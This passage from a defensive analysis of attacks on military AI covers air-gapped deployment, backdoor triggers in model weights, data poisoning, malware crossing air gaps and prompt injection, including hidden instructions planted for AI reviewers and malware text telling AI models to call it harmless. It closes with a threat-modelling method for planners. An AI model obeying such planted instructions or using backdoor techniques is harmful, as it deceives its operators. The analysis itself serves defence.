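for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. $M$ is the training procedure, $S$ is any set of possible models, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. A small $\varepsilon$ means that the finished model would have been almost as likely without the record, so nobody can learn much about that record from the model. With $\varepsilon = 2$, an attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that a record was in the data can become at most about 88 percent sure. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is about 52 percent.

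The noise makes the model worse. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with $\varepsilon = 2$. Google found no sign of memorised text, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. That may be acceptable for a narrow tool trained on very sensitive records, but much less so for an assistant meant to compete with commercial ones.

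The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, and Lohn points out that it doesn't hide traits that many contributors share. This seriously limits its use for classified data, because a record in VaultGemma is a passage of 1,024 tokens, while a secret operation might appear in dozens of reports. For ten related passages, the effective $\varepsilon$ is 20 and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so the guarantee offers practically no protection. A builder could treat all the reports about an operation as a single record, but somebody would first have to identify them, and the training would need much more noise.

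## What does cutting the network connection still prevent?

Outsiders can't query an air-gapped system, so isolation prevents them from using queries to copy the model better than any limit on its outputs would. Isolation also makes the model's weights much harder to steal. It does far less to stop an adversary from influencing the model's answers, because the system still takes in images, documents and software from outside.

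Cutting the network connection mostly stops hackers who need a live connection, but loyal staff can still carry in a poisoned data set or a misleading article without knowing it. Officials sometimes overlook this risk. In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Ashutosh Dixit, said that people "cannot do cyber attack" on its networks because they are air-gapped, and named insiders as the threat, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*.

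### How an air-gapped system gets its data

Suppose the drone vehicle-finder runs on a ground-station server with a dedicated link to the drone and no connection to any outside network. A courier brings the first version of the model on an encrypted drive. Staff scan the files on a separate machine, check their signatures and copy them onto the server. They do the same for software fixes, retrained models and new training images. Smith and Ingram point out that most organisations can't afford to collect and label enough data themselves, so some of those images probably came from a public or commercial collection.

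Couriers are too slow for data that arrives all day. A unit can instead install a data diode, which has a transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside, so that nothing can travel back. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose receiving data by satellite or television broadcast, also so that nothing can travel back. By their estimate, a compressed model with 2 billion parameters is about 1 gigabyte and takes 2.5 minutes to broadcast. One with 70 billion parameters is about 35 gigabytes, which would take almost an hour and a half at the same rate. Checking that a model has no backdoor is much harder than getting it across the gap.

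Large classified networks are harder to seal than a single server, because the more people and machines share a network, the more often somebody will need to bring something in. The Pentagon wants to extend GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Malware that crossed the gap

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The security company Symantec analyzed it that year and speculated that a contractor or insider might have brought it in, perhaps unknowingly, and that removable drives carried it to the isolated computers that programmed the plant's controllers. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes an earlier version that somebody had to install by hand or pass on in an infected file, and argues that contractors later spread the worm to their other clients through their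 laptops.

Two years before Stuxnet was discovered, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East. The malware spread through classified and unclassified systems at US Central Command, according to Hindustan Times.

The security company ESET (2021) studied 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives to cross the gap. About half could only carry data out, so the attackers had no way to send new commands. Attackers have kept using USB drives. A group called GoldenJackal used its tools against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and an EU country's government organisation between 2022 and 2024, according to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024). Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes North Korean malware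 that can carry commands in and stolen files out on removable drives.

All of these attacks needed a person to carry something to the isolated system, and most needed malicious code to run there. A defender can make both much harder by restricting removable drives and scanning everything that arrives. But scanning does little against an attack that contains no malicious code, such as a poisoned image or a false article.

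### What isolation removes and what it leaves

The table covers a system with a true air gap and careful staff. The entries are inferences from how each attack works, because nobody has published a comparison of the same AI system with and without a network connection.

| Channel | What isolation removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Repeated tests of a pattern on the deployed model | Altered scenes, prepared on a stand-in model |
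| Training data | Live changes to the data, and quick checks on whether they worked | Data that someone poisoned before it crossed, and staged events that the army's own sensors record |
| Supply chain | Remote commands to a planted component, and its reports back | Backdoors and malicious code in whatever staff install |
| Material read in use | A hijacked model's ability to send data out | False documents, and documents with hidden instructions |
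| Outputs | Queries by outsiders, and remote copying of the weights | Insiders, captured equipment and behaviour that the enemy can see |

The row on reading material depends heavily on who wrote the documents. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes an isolated service for more than 10,000 hospital workers, which blocks outgoing traffic by default. It argues that AI agents on such a system would also face less risk of prompt injection, because they would read only trusted internal records. That assumption may hold for a hospital, although its records presumably include letters from outside, but it is a poor one for an intelligence service, whose internal records include documents that the enemy wrote.

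*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends restricting an agent's tools and asking a person to confirm sensitive actions. An isolated system needs those precautions too, because an injected instruction can do damage without sending anything out.

### Why a trigger needs no connection

Ordinary malware often waits for a command from the attacker's server. If the infected machine can't reach that server, the command never arrives. A backdoor in a model's weights doesn't need a command from a server, because its trigger is part of the input.

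In the poisoned truck classifier from earlier, the camera delivers the trigger. When a drone films a truck with a white cross on its roof, the truck disappears from the analyst's screen, even if the server has no network connection. With a language model, the trigger could be a date or a phrase in an article that staff carry in on a disk.

Stuxnet's makers had a similar problem with ordinary code. Symantec's analysts concluded that the makers built all the sabotage functions into the worm because its target probably had no outgoing internet access. In the earlier version that Langner analysed, a rare combination of conditions inside the plant started the attack. The code then replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor readings to the operators while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges.

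### Attacking blind

An attacker who can't reach the model has to choose the trigger in advance, perhaps years before using it. The trigger has to be rare enough that nobody sets it off by accident, but simple enough for soldiers to paint on a truck. It also has to keep working through every change the defender makes in the meantime.

Langner thinks Stuxnet's early version was so closely fitted to its target that any change to the plant's configuration might have made it useless. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each group, which would have had that effect. The attackers switched to a much simpler method in 2009, and one possible explanation Langner gives is that the first method had achieved nothing.

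Uncertainty at each step adds up. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the builder picks the backdoored model, a 50 percent chance that the backdoor survives adaptation and compression, and a 50 percent chance that the trigger shows up clearly enough from the air:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$$

An attacker with query access could check the first two before risking a truck, but an attacker without it has to act on a 12.5 percent chance.

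Using the trigger may not settle the question either. Say a truck gets through 80 percent of the time with no working backdoor and 95 percent of the time with one. If one marked truck gets through, the chance that the backdoor works rises only to

$$\frac{0.125 \times 0.95}{0.125 \times 0.95 + 0.875 \times 0.80} \approx 0.145$$

The truck may have survived because the drone's sensors were pointed elsewhere. These numbers are made up, but an attacker in the field would face the same difficulty.

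This makes a backdoor in an isolated system too unreliable for an operation to depend on. It is still worth planting if doing so takes few resources and failure does no harm. Marking 50 trucks that would have driven the route anyway carries little risk, unless the defender has found the trigger and starts looking for marked trucks. The attacker can't switch the backdoor off then. Langner makes the same point about Stuxnet, whose makers had no technical means of disabling the code on controllers it had already infected.

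### What isolation costs the defender

Cutting the network connection delays fixes. If staff carry in updates once a month, a fix released on a random day waits about 15 days on average, plus any time for testing. Weekly transfers would cut the wait to three or four days, but would raise the number of chances to bring in something harmful from 12 a year to 52.

Isolation also slows cleanup after an intrusion. A hacking group called Velvet Ant kept access to isolated networks for up to 10 years, according to ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026). The group had entered through internet-connected machines, so the isolation was incomplete, but it still hindered the defenders. According to SecurityBrief UK, most of the affected machines couldn't download clean software, so the response team had to match replacement parts to each one and test the process in a separate laboratory first.

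Cutting the network connection also limits outside monitoring. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' machines, and ESET notes that air-gapped machines send none. Srinivasan and Vasu acknowledge that, with a one-way channel, an operator issuing an urgent order to shut out a compromised terminal has to wait for the next broadcast and gets no direct confirmation that the order arrived.

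Isolated systems probably also run older models, though the public evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). An air-gapped version would presumably take longer. Keeping a model in service for years also helps the blind attacker, because a trigger or camouflage pattern designed for that model stays useful for longer.

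### Is physical presence all that remains?

Srinivasan and Vasu claim much more for isolation. They describe a terminal that runs its own model, receives signed data over a one-way channel and has no network interface. They argue that this design removes every network attack by a remote adversary, and that the remaining threat is "bounded to line-of-sight physical presence".

Part of the argument is sound, because a network worm spreads along connections between machines and a terminal with no network interface has none. This is close to true by definition, but it rules out a large class of real attacks.

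The wider proof has a gap. Srinivasan and Vasu argue that a remote attack needs a channel that the adversary can reach from far away and write to, and that the terminal reads. They check the terminal's antenna, USB ports, camera and microphone and find none that meets all three conditions. They rule out the antenna partly because the terminal rejects any data without a valid signature.

But as with signed model files, a signature doesn't rule out tampering before the signing. Suppose an intelligence unit collects a foreign news article, signs it and broadcasts it to the terminal. If an adversary planted a false claim in the article, the terminal will accept the article, even though the adversary never went near the building. A poisoned data set or a backdoored model can arrive the same way. Srinivasan and Vasu treat a compromised broadcaster as a supply-chain threat and state that they assume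 trustworthy hardware, but neither point covers a broadcaster who unknowingly signs bad material.

This treatment of the camera suits a clinic, where staff control who stands in front of it, but a military drone films ground that the enemy may hold. Somebody has to be there to paint the truck's roof, but guards around the server can't stop them.

Srinivasan and Vasu also use the word "physical" too loosely. Their terminal exchanges data with a patient's phone through optical codes, and they accept that someone who hacked the phone could use its camera to steal a session key. They count this as a physical attack because the phone is in the room, even though the hacker could be on another continent. Their claim therefore holds for network intrusion into the terminal, but it badly understates what else an adversary can do.

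### Can someone attack an air-gapped model?

Cutting the network connection stops attackers from tuning their attacks against the real system and makes it harder for them to tell whether the attacks worked. Altered scenes, poisoned data, backdoored components and false documents can still compromise an isolated model's integrity by changing its answers.

Cutting the network connection only partly protects availability. Outsiders can't flood the system with queries, but an enemy can still fill the scene with decoys until analysts stop trusting the detections. Sabotage code in an update can also shut the system down on a preset date.

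Cutting the network connection protects confidentiality most. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) notes that an attacker may have to compromise part of the system itself to learn a model's parameters, while prompt injection may take only a compromised source of information. An attacker who gets in must also get the data out, and researchers have found many ways to do this without a network connection. Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, reports one from October that works partly through changes in phone charging, but only on an already compromised computer.

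These methods are also slow. One radio technique sends up to 60 bytes a second, according to Hindustan Times. At that speed, a 3,000-character report would take 50 seconds to send, while the 35-gigabyte model would take more than 18 years. Isolation therefore protects a model's weights from such leaks much better than it protects a short secret, though an insider with a USB drive could copy either in minutes.

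All 17 sets of malware in ESET's study were for spying, and at least one was also for sabotage. This doesn't contradict the ranking, because those attacks relied on drives that travelled back out. A unit that lets data in through a diode and destroys every drive it brings in would block that route but still accept the enemy's documents. Power plants often install the diode the other way round, so that monitoring data can leave but commands can't enter. A system for watching an enemy can't do that, because it would have nothing to analyse.

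## Have adversaries used these channels, and is the threat overstated?

Adversaries have used some of these channels for years. Spammers get messages past filters that use machine learning, criminals have fooled a face-recognition system at a tax office, and companies have copied commercial language models through their outputs. There is far less public evidence of attacks on military models. In the best-known wartime example, Russia laid tyres on its bombers, but the missiles involved may not have used machine learning.

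### What the catalogues count

The main public catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It held 33 case studies in October 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), but not all of them are real attacks. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) said it also drew new case studies from realistic exercises in which friendly hackers act as attackers. MITRE now grades each technique as feasible (it has worked in research), demonstrated (it has worked on a realistic system in an exercise) or realized (a real attacker has used it). Cunningham (2026) announced in May that readers can filter the catalogue by grade.

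In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. They left out Microsoft's Tay chatbot because its users had corrupted it by hand. Six of the eight were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that somebody had found and reported. Another was Google's 2011 complaint that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft disputed.

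Only the eighth was plainly criminal. Fraudsters in China stole photographs of faces, animated them so that a government face-recognition system would accept them as live, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. MITRE puts the losses at over $77 million. The fraudsters used the system much as an ordinary applicant would. Raff and colleagues point out that fingerprints or in-person registration would have made the fraud much harder.

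Larger databases are even less useful for counting attacks. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it includes any alleged harm or near-harm involving AI, so many entries are accidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) analysed 6,639 labelled "incidents", but 95 percent came from databases that list software flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them.

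Companies sometimes blur the same distinction. The security company Trend Micro says its ATLAS case study draws on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but its figures measure how many systems were exposed. It found over 8,000 unprotected online repositories of software packages, 70 percent of which let outsiders change the contents. Some confirmed attacks have little to do with models. For example, *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a September 2025 presentation, covers recent malicious attacks on the systems that host AI.

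### Sorting the record

People have also used prompt injection outside the laboratory. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A month earlier, the security company Check Point had described malware with embedded text instructing AI models to report the malware as harmless, though this failed on the models Check Point tested.

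The table sorts these cases and the ones from earlier sections by how good the evidence is.

| Channel | Hostile use with good evidence | Reported, but unconfirmed or disputed | Shown by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Face-recognition fraud in China | Tyres and paint meant to fool recognition software in Ukraine | Patches on vehicles, stickers on roads |
| Training data | Users teaching Tay to be abusive | The Pravda network shaping what models learn | Backdoors from 250 documents |
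| Supply chain | Malicious code in public model files | Deliberate backdoors in foreign models and chips | Backdoors in weights |
| Material read in use | Spam, phishing, hidden instructions in papers | Pravda articles written for chatbots to find | Hijacked agents, poisoned retrieval |
| Outputs | Mass copying of American language models, which China denies | The Chinese government's knowledge of that copying | Recovery of training text |

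The best-documented channel overall is material that a system reads, mainly because of spam and phishing. Copying models through their outputs is the best-documented activity that governments link to a rival state. No case with good evidence is an attack on a military model. The two incidents from the 2026 Iran war that people most often blamed on AI, the near-boarding of a Chinese ship and the strike on a school, both look like mistakes.

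### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images of Russia's Engels-2 air base showed bombers with something covering their wings, which sharper images showed to be tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* argued that the tyres were most likely meant to confuse missiles that recognise a target by its infrared shape. Ukraine had first used a land-attack version of its Neptune missile on 23 August.

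A Ukrainian official told the outlet that this missile flies to a set location by GPS and then uses an infrared camera to look for a target that matches a pre-loaded image. This doesn't require machine learning. A very simple image matcher could treat every pixel as either light or dark and calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{matching pixels} - \text{mismatched pixels}}{\text{all pixels}}$$

A perfect match scores 1. If tyres change 30 percent of the pixels, the score falls to 0.4, and a missile that required 0.5 would reject the bomber. Such a matcher has no training data to poison and no learned parameters, but covering the target can defeat it, as it can a neural network. Espreso's *Controversial detail about modified Neptune missile* (2023) cites the military outlet Defense Express, which noted that Ukraine could have adapted the missile in several ways, so the Neptune's software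 may be more sophisticated than this.

The missile explanation is plausible but not certain. Engels-2 is about 300 miles from Ukraine, and the Neptune's reported range was about 250 miles, so the missile would have needed changes to reach the base. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite imagery suggests Russia tries to protect its aircraft with car tires* cites a military blogger who wrote that the Russians said the tyres protected the bombers from drones. The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023) reported that some of the covered aircraft had no engines, which prompted further theories.

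A year later, the missile explanation seemed to get official backing. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* said in its headline that the US military had confirmed this explanation. The article relied on remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a think-tank event on 13 September 2024.

The transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), doesn't support that headline. Moore gave a "classic unclassified example" in which many computer-vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. She didn't mention Russia or any missile in that passage. She was arguing that users should be able to retrain a model themselves when an enemy changes how things look, because an enemy who learns that tyres no longer work will put something else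 on the wings.

She may well have had Engels-2 in mind, but her remark is evidence only that tyres can confuse some learned models, not of why Russia used them or what software they were used against. DroneXL (2024) repeated the misreading in October, when it used the same quotation to explain why Russia had put up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, a base in the Arctic.

We don't know whether the tyres have ever saved an aircraft. Ukrainian drones attacked the Arctic base on 1 June 2025, and Janes (2025) reported that radar images from two days later showed four destroyed Tu-95 bombers. Ukraine's security service said that people flew the drones and that AI took over on some that lost their signal. A pilot watching video can recognise a bomber under tyres, so the losses don't show how well the tyres work against a learned model.

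### Painted ships and flat bombers

Russia has also painted the bows and sterns of warships in the Black Sea black. Observers disagree about whether this was meant to fool people or software. Naval News, in *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea*, thought the target was Ukrainian drone operators, who might mistake a frigate for something else. The War Zone thought it was the image-matching software in Storm Shadow missiles. *Russian Navy Deceptive Camouflage* noted that the first four ships to get the paint all carried Kalibr cruise missiles, which suggests that Russia was protecting its most valuable ships but doesn't settle which target it had in mind.

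British military intelligence favoured the explanation that the disguises were meant to fool people. According to Euromaidan Press (2024), it assessed in March 2024 that the paint was likely meant to make ships look smaller and less worth attacking, and that ship silhouettes on quays were probably meant to confuse drone operators. It didn't expect these methods to reduce Russian losses much (Ukrainska Pravda, *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft*, 2024).

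Russia also painted silhouettes of aircraft on the ground at nine air bases. The War Zone thought these were mainly meant to fool satellites, but found that commercial satellite images were sharp enough to distinguish the paintings from real bombers. A flat painting also looks less like an aircraft when viewed from a missile approaching at a shallow angle.

The clearest official statement about decoys and algorithms comes from the United States and is about its own decoys. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 wouldn't be enough, because an enemy's algorithms would reject it immediately. A decoy also has to imitate an aircraft's signature and daily routine. This suggests that the US Air Force already plans to deceive machines as well as people.

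### Do real attackers need clever methods?

The sceptical literature began with *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which criticised how research papers on defences described the attacker. Well over fifty of those papers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing real case in which an attacker had to make a change that nobody could see. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

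The paper describes real attackers, such as pirates who crop or re-film pay-per-view broadcasts to get them past copyright filters. Viewers can see the changes but don't mind, because they want the pirates to succeed. Spammers and malware writers likewise change their material as much as they need to. The paper therefore gives good reason not to judge military risk by how well a model resists invisible changes, but it does little to show that military models are safe.

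Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for attackers who used the calculated methods that researchers study. They found none in the AI Incident Database. They then got data on about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detection model uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the model's training data. The team looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades.

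That is useful evidence about ordinary criminals, but the sample contains only pages that left the model unsure. A skilled attacker would aim for a page that made the model confidently answer "safe," and such a page wouldn't have gone to a human expert. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Later papers often repeat the finding without a new search. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intruders. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it shouldn't count as a second, more recent result.

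Apruzzese and colleagues have stronger evidence on effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winners needed only 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the number of queries, which research papers usually count, doesn't measure the attacker's time. RAND similarly concluded that hiding a vehicle with a net usually takes less effort than using a calculated patch.

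Raff and colleagues ask when a defender should accept a less accurate model that resists attack. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $k$ the harm from an error an attacker causes, compared with an ordinary error. Suppose that attacks always fool the ordinary model, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. Ignoring training costs, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

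$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

If a model is 95 percent accurate, 1 percent of inputs are attacks, and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error ($k=1$), $z$ is 0.95 percentage points. Robust models usually lose more accuracy than that, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build one. But $z$ rises to 8.7 points if a missed missile launcher does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error ($k=10$), and to 48 points if it does a hundred times as much ($k=100$). Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, and they say governments are at special risk because their adversaries are states with enormous resources.

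Sceptics also point out that the people who build these systems don't worry much. In one study that Raff and colleagues cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. But *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 72 practitioners that found low awareness of the threats, so some builders may be unworried because they haven't heard of them. In the paper's own survey, concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, though with only 12 participants this is weak evidence at best.

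### Is any of this new?

The Atlantic Council found that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability. It based this finding on interviews, a workshop and hypothetical scenarios, so the finding is an expert judgement rather than a count of attacks. The Council considers people the weakest part of an AI system because they fall for phishing and lose skills as they hand work to machines.

The finding is mostly right about what attackers want to do, since people used camouflage and false reports before computer vision and language models existed. The remedies have changed more, for both adversarial patches and prompt injection, because nobody can point to the faulty lines of code that make a model classify a patch as an empty road. Armies also used to deceive one analyst at a time, whereas a flaw in a shared model can affect every unit that uses it.

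The study also predicts that the consequences will differ, so its finding is better read as advice than as reassurance. It implies that the people who already deal with cyber security and deception should handle this problem too.

### What missing evidence can show

People who take the threat more seriously reply that much of the evidence would never become public. Lohn said in the SIGNAL article, which CSET also published, that engineers' comments had led him to believe that real attackers had already struck commercial AI. He said victims were reluctant to talk about it: "It's more of a nod and a wink." His account is second-hand and he named no victim, so it can't confirm any particular attack.

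Some victims may not know they have been attacked. Neal Ziring of the NSA said in the same article that research on detecting attacks was far less mature than research on carrying them out. The Atlantic Council says that as military AI grows more complex, interference becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary failure. An armed force that does discover an attack on a classified system also has good reasons not to tell the enemy.

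How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how often an attack would come to light. If $n$ attacks happen and each has an independent chance $d$ of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If there had been 20 attacks and each had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about one in a million. If each had a 5 percent chance, it would be 36 percent. The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks that many people would notice, and weak evidence against a few attacks on secret systems. The claim that an attack would have been kept secret is not evidence that one took place.

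The lack of public reports is also stronger evidence for some channels than for others. Soldiers and satellites photograph vehicles constantly, so if an army painted strange patterns on hundreds of trucks, pictures would probably appear. Photographs wouldn't reveal a poisoned data set, and a backdoor may stay unused until a crisis.

Most of the sceptical studies also date from 2018 to 2023, when attackers had less to gain. The Pentagon had not yet launched GenAI.mil, and Maven did not yet have 100,000 users. Few adversaries would have spent years preparing an attack on a model that hardly anyone relied on. Raff and colleagues expected attacks on models to eventually become the easiest way into a system if defenders improve only their ordinary security.

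## How should planners build a threat model that covers these channels?

Planners have to choose defences for military models without knowing how often anyone attacks them. The best place to start is the failure that would harm the mission most. They can then work back through everything that influences the model, including influences that involve no break-in. This won't produce reliable probabilities, but it should show which safeguards would fail together and how long a unit might keep trusting a model that an enemy has fooled.

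### Where a network-centred threat model falls short

Planners who think mainly about networks usually make three assumptions that are partly wrong for learned models. They assume that the system has a perimeter, that an attacker has to break through it, and that a patch will remove a flaw once someone finds it.

Much of what shapes a model lies outside the perimeter. Vassilev and colleagues note that no single organisation usually controls all the data behind a large model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written by a committee advising the US Air Force, adds data, model suppliers and later retraining to the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to enter a system, affect it or take data out.

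An attack may also leave no trace of a break-in. Security staff can look for stolen passwords or strange network traffic, but putting an odd pattern on a truck's roof involves neither. Automatic alarms for altered inputs are unlikely to catch such attacks either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

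Two of the main sources seem to disagree about how hard it is to patch a model. Lohn compares the weaknesses of learned models to hardware flaws, which are notoriously difficult to fix. Zhang and colleagues at RAND say that updating a model against an attack is often trivial once defenders have detected it. Both can be right, because the enemy can design a new attack after defenders retrain the model against a known one.

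Planners should extend their existing threat model to cover AI instead of writing a separate one. The Air Force committee judged that traditional threats, such as insiders and software flaws, often outweigh the new ones, and that strong cyber defence is the first protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

### NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's catalogue

The NIST taxonomy is useful as a checklist because it links each attack to the capabilities it requires. A backdoor planted through data, for example, requires some control over both the training data and the later input, so the defender has two chances to stop it. But Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't cover how an organisation should decide whether to use AI given these attacks, or how much risk to accept. They also leave attacks on the underlying servers to existing cyber security guides.

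MITRE's ATLAS catalogue sorts attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to do at each stage. The May 2026 release held about 101 techniques, according to CyberDefenders' glossary, up from 66 in MITRE ATLAS's own notes for September 2025. Two of the catalogue's 16 categories are specific to AI, one covering the kind of access an attacker has to the model and the other covering preparation, such as training a stand-in model. ATLAS also extends beyond networks, with an entry on physical countermeasures, reproduced by the threat-sharing project MISP, that includes patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers aimed at sensors.

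The number of entries a threat catalog has on a subject is a poor guide to how dangerous that subject is. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to the ATLAS catalog and expanded its coverage of language models and AI agents. The contributors they thank are mostly banks, technology companies and security firms, few of which do military work such as searching for missile launchers from the air.

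ATLAS lists mitigations too, but a planner has to know the system to choose among them. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* gives more guidance on choosing them and builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies generally use already.

### Seven steps

Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that security testers begin with the outcome a system must preserve and then map the ways an adversary could influence it. Zhang and colleagues add questions about the enemy: whether they would want to interfere with this mission, what they could plausibly do, and what it would cost them. Combining these suggestions gives a method with seven steps:

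1. Describe the mission failure to avoid, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
2. List everything that influences the model over its life, from the first training data to the latest update.
3. Name the people who could change each item, including anyone who might do so by accident.
4. Estimate the knowledge, money, time and physical access that each attack would take.
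5. Ask whether a simpler attack would cause the same failure.
6. Check whether existing safeguards would catch the attack, and estimate how long the unit would take to notice and recover.
7. Choose controls.

It helps to do the first step before looking at any list of attacks, because a team that starts with the list will probably spend its time on the famous attacks, whether or not they threaten the mission.

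### The vehicle-finder as a worked case

Suppose a unit uses the drone vehicle-finder to watch a road for missile launchers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The failure to avoid is a launcher driving along the road for half an hour without any analyst learning of it in time to act. Mistaking a bus for a launcher is a different failure and needs its own analysis, because fixing one can worsen the other. If the unit lowers the confidence level at which the system draws a box, the system will find more launchers but also mislabel more buses.

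The next two steps produce an inventory. The unit also has a radar detector, and the last column shows which influences affect both detectors.

| What influences the camera model | Who could change it | Does it also affect the radar detector? |
|---|---|---|
| A general vision model from a public site | Its publisher, or someone who alters the copy | Yes, the builder started both detectors from it |
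| A public collection of overhead photographs | Contributors and the maintainer | No |
| The army's own footage | An enemy who stages what the drone films | Partly, because both sensors recorded the same exercises |
| Labels on the images | The contractor's labellers | Yes, the same team did both |
| Software libraries and the compression tool | Their developers | Yes |
| The scene below the drone | Enemy troops and civilians | Yes, though radar responds to different changes |
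| The confidence level for drawing a box | The unit's own staff | No |
| Analysts' past decisions, which the builder uses for retraining | Analysts, and an enemy who can mislead them | Yes |

Planners can easily overlook the last row. If the enemy puts out inflatable launchers every day, analysts will get used to rejecting launcher-shaped objects. Some of their rejections may be wrong, and the builder will then train the next version of the model on those mistakes.

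For the fourth step, planners might consider a printed pattern on the launcher's roof. The enemy would need a stand-in model, photographs of the launcher from likely angles, and a good guess about the drone's height. This drone flies at 3,000 metres, far above the 60 metres of the successful field test described earlier. A powerful zoom lens would make up some of the difference.

A simpler attack would be to cover the launcher with canvas so that it looks like an ordinary lorry. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and also fools the analyst. If a planner bought software to find adversarial patches, it would block the harder attack but not this one.

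The canvas cover is a weaker substitute for a backdoor in the public vision model, because somebody has to fit a cover to each launcher and analysts may learn to recognise the shape underneath. A backdoor could affect every drone whose software came from the same model, on a day the enemy chooses. The fifth step therefore gives the planner good reason to worry less about patches, but much less reason to dismiss backdoors.

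### Sensors that fail together

Adding sensors seems an obvious safeguard. Suppose the unit adds an infrared camera, so that it has three sensors, and each misses 10 percent of launchers. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same launcher only 0.1 percent of the time:

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw that blinds all three at once. The chance that every sensor misses the launcher becomes

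$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051$$

That is about 51 times higher. Buying better sensors, each of which misses only 5 percent of launchers, would reduce it from 5.1 to 5.0 percent. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce it to 2.6 percent.

Planners can check the inventory for flaws that components share. In this example, both detectors began with the same public model and learned from labels made by the same team, so a backdoor or a dishonest labeller could affect both. Starting the radar detector from a different model would remove the first of these shared dependencies. Some shared causes of failure are unrelated to AI, such as a metal roof that hides a launcher from all three sensors.

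The unit also has to decide how to combine the sensors' readings. The calculation above assumed that one detection is enough. If the unit instead requires detections from two sensors, it would miss a launcher 2.8 percent of the time from independent misses alone. If the enemy can blind the camera completely, the unit would miss a launcher 19 percent of the time with the two-sensor rule and 1 percent with the one-sensor rule.

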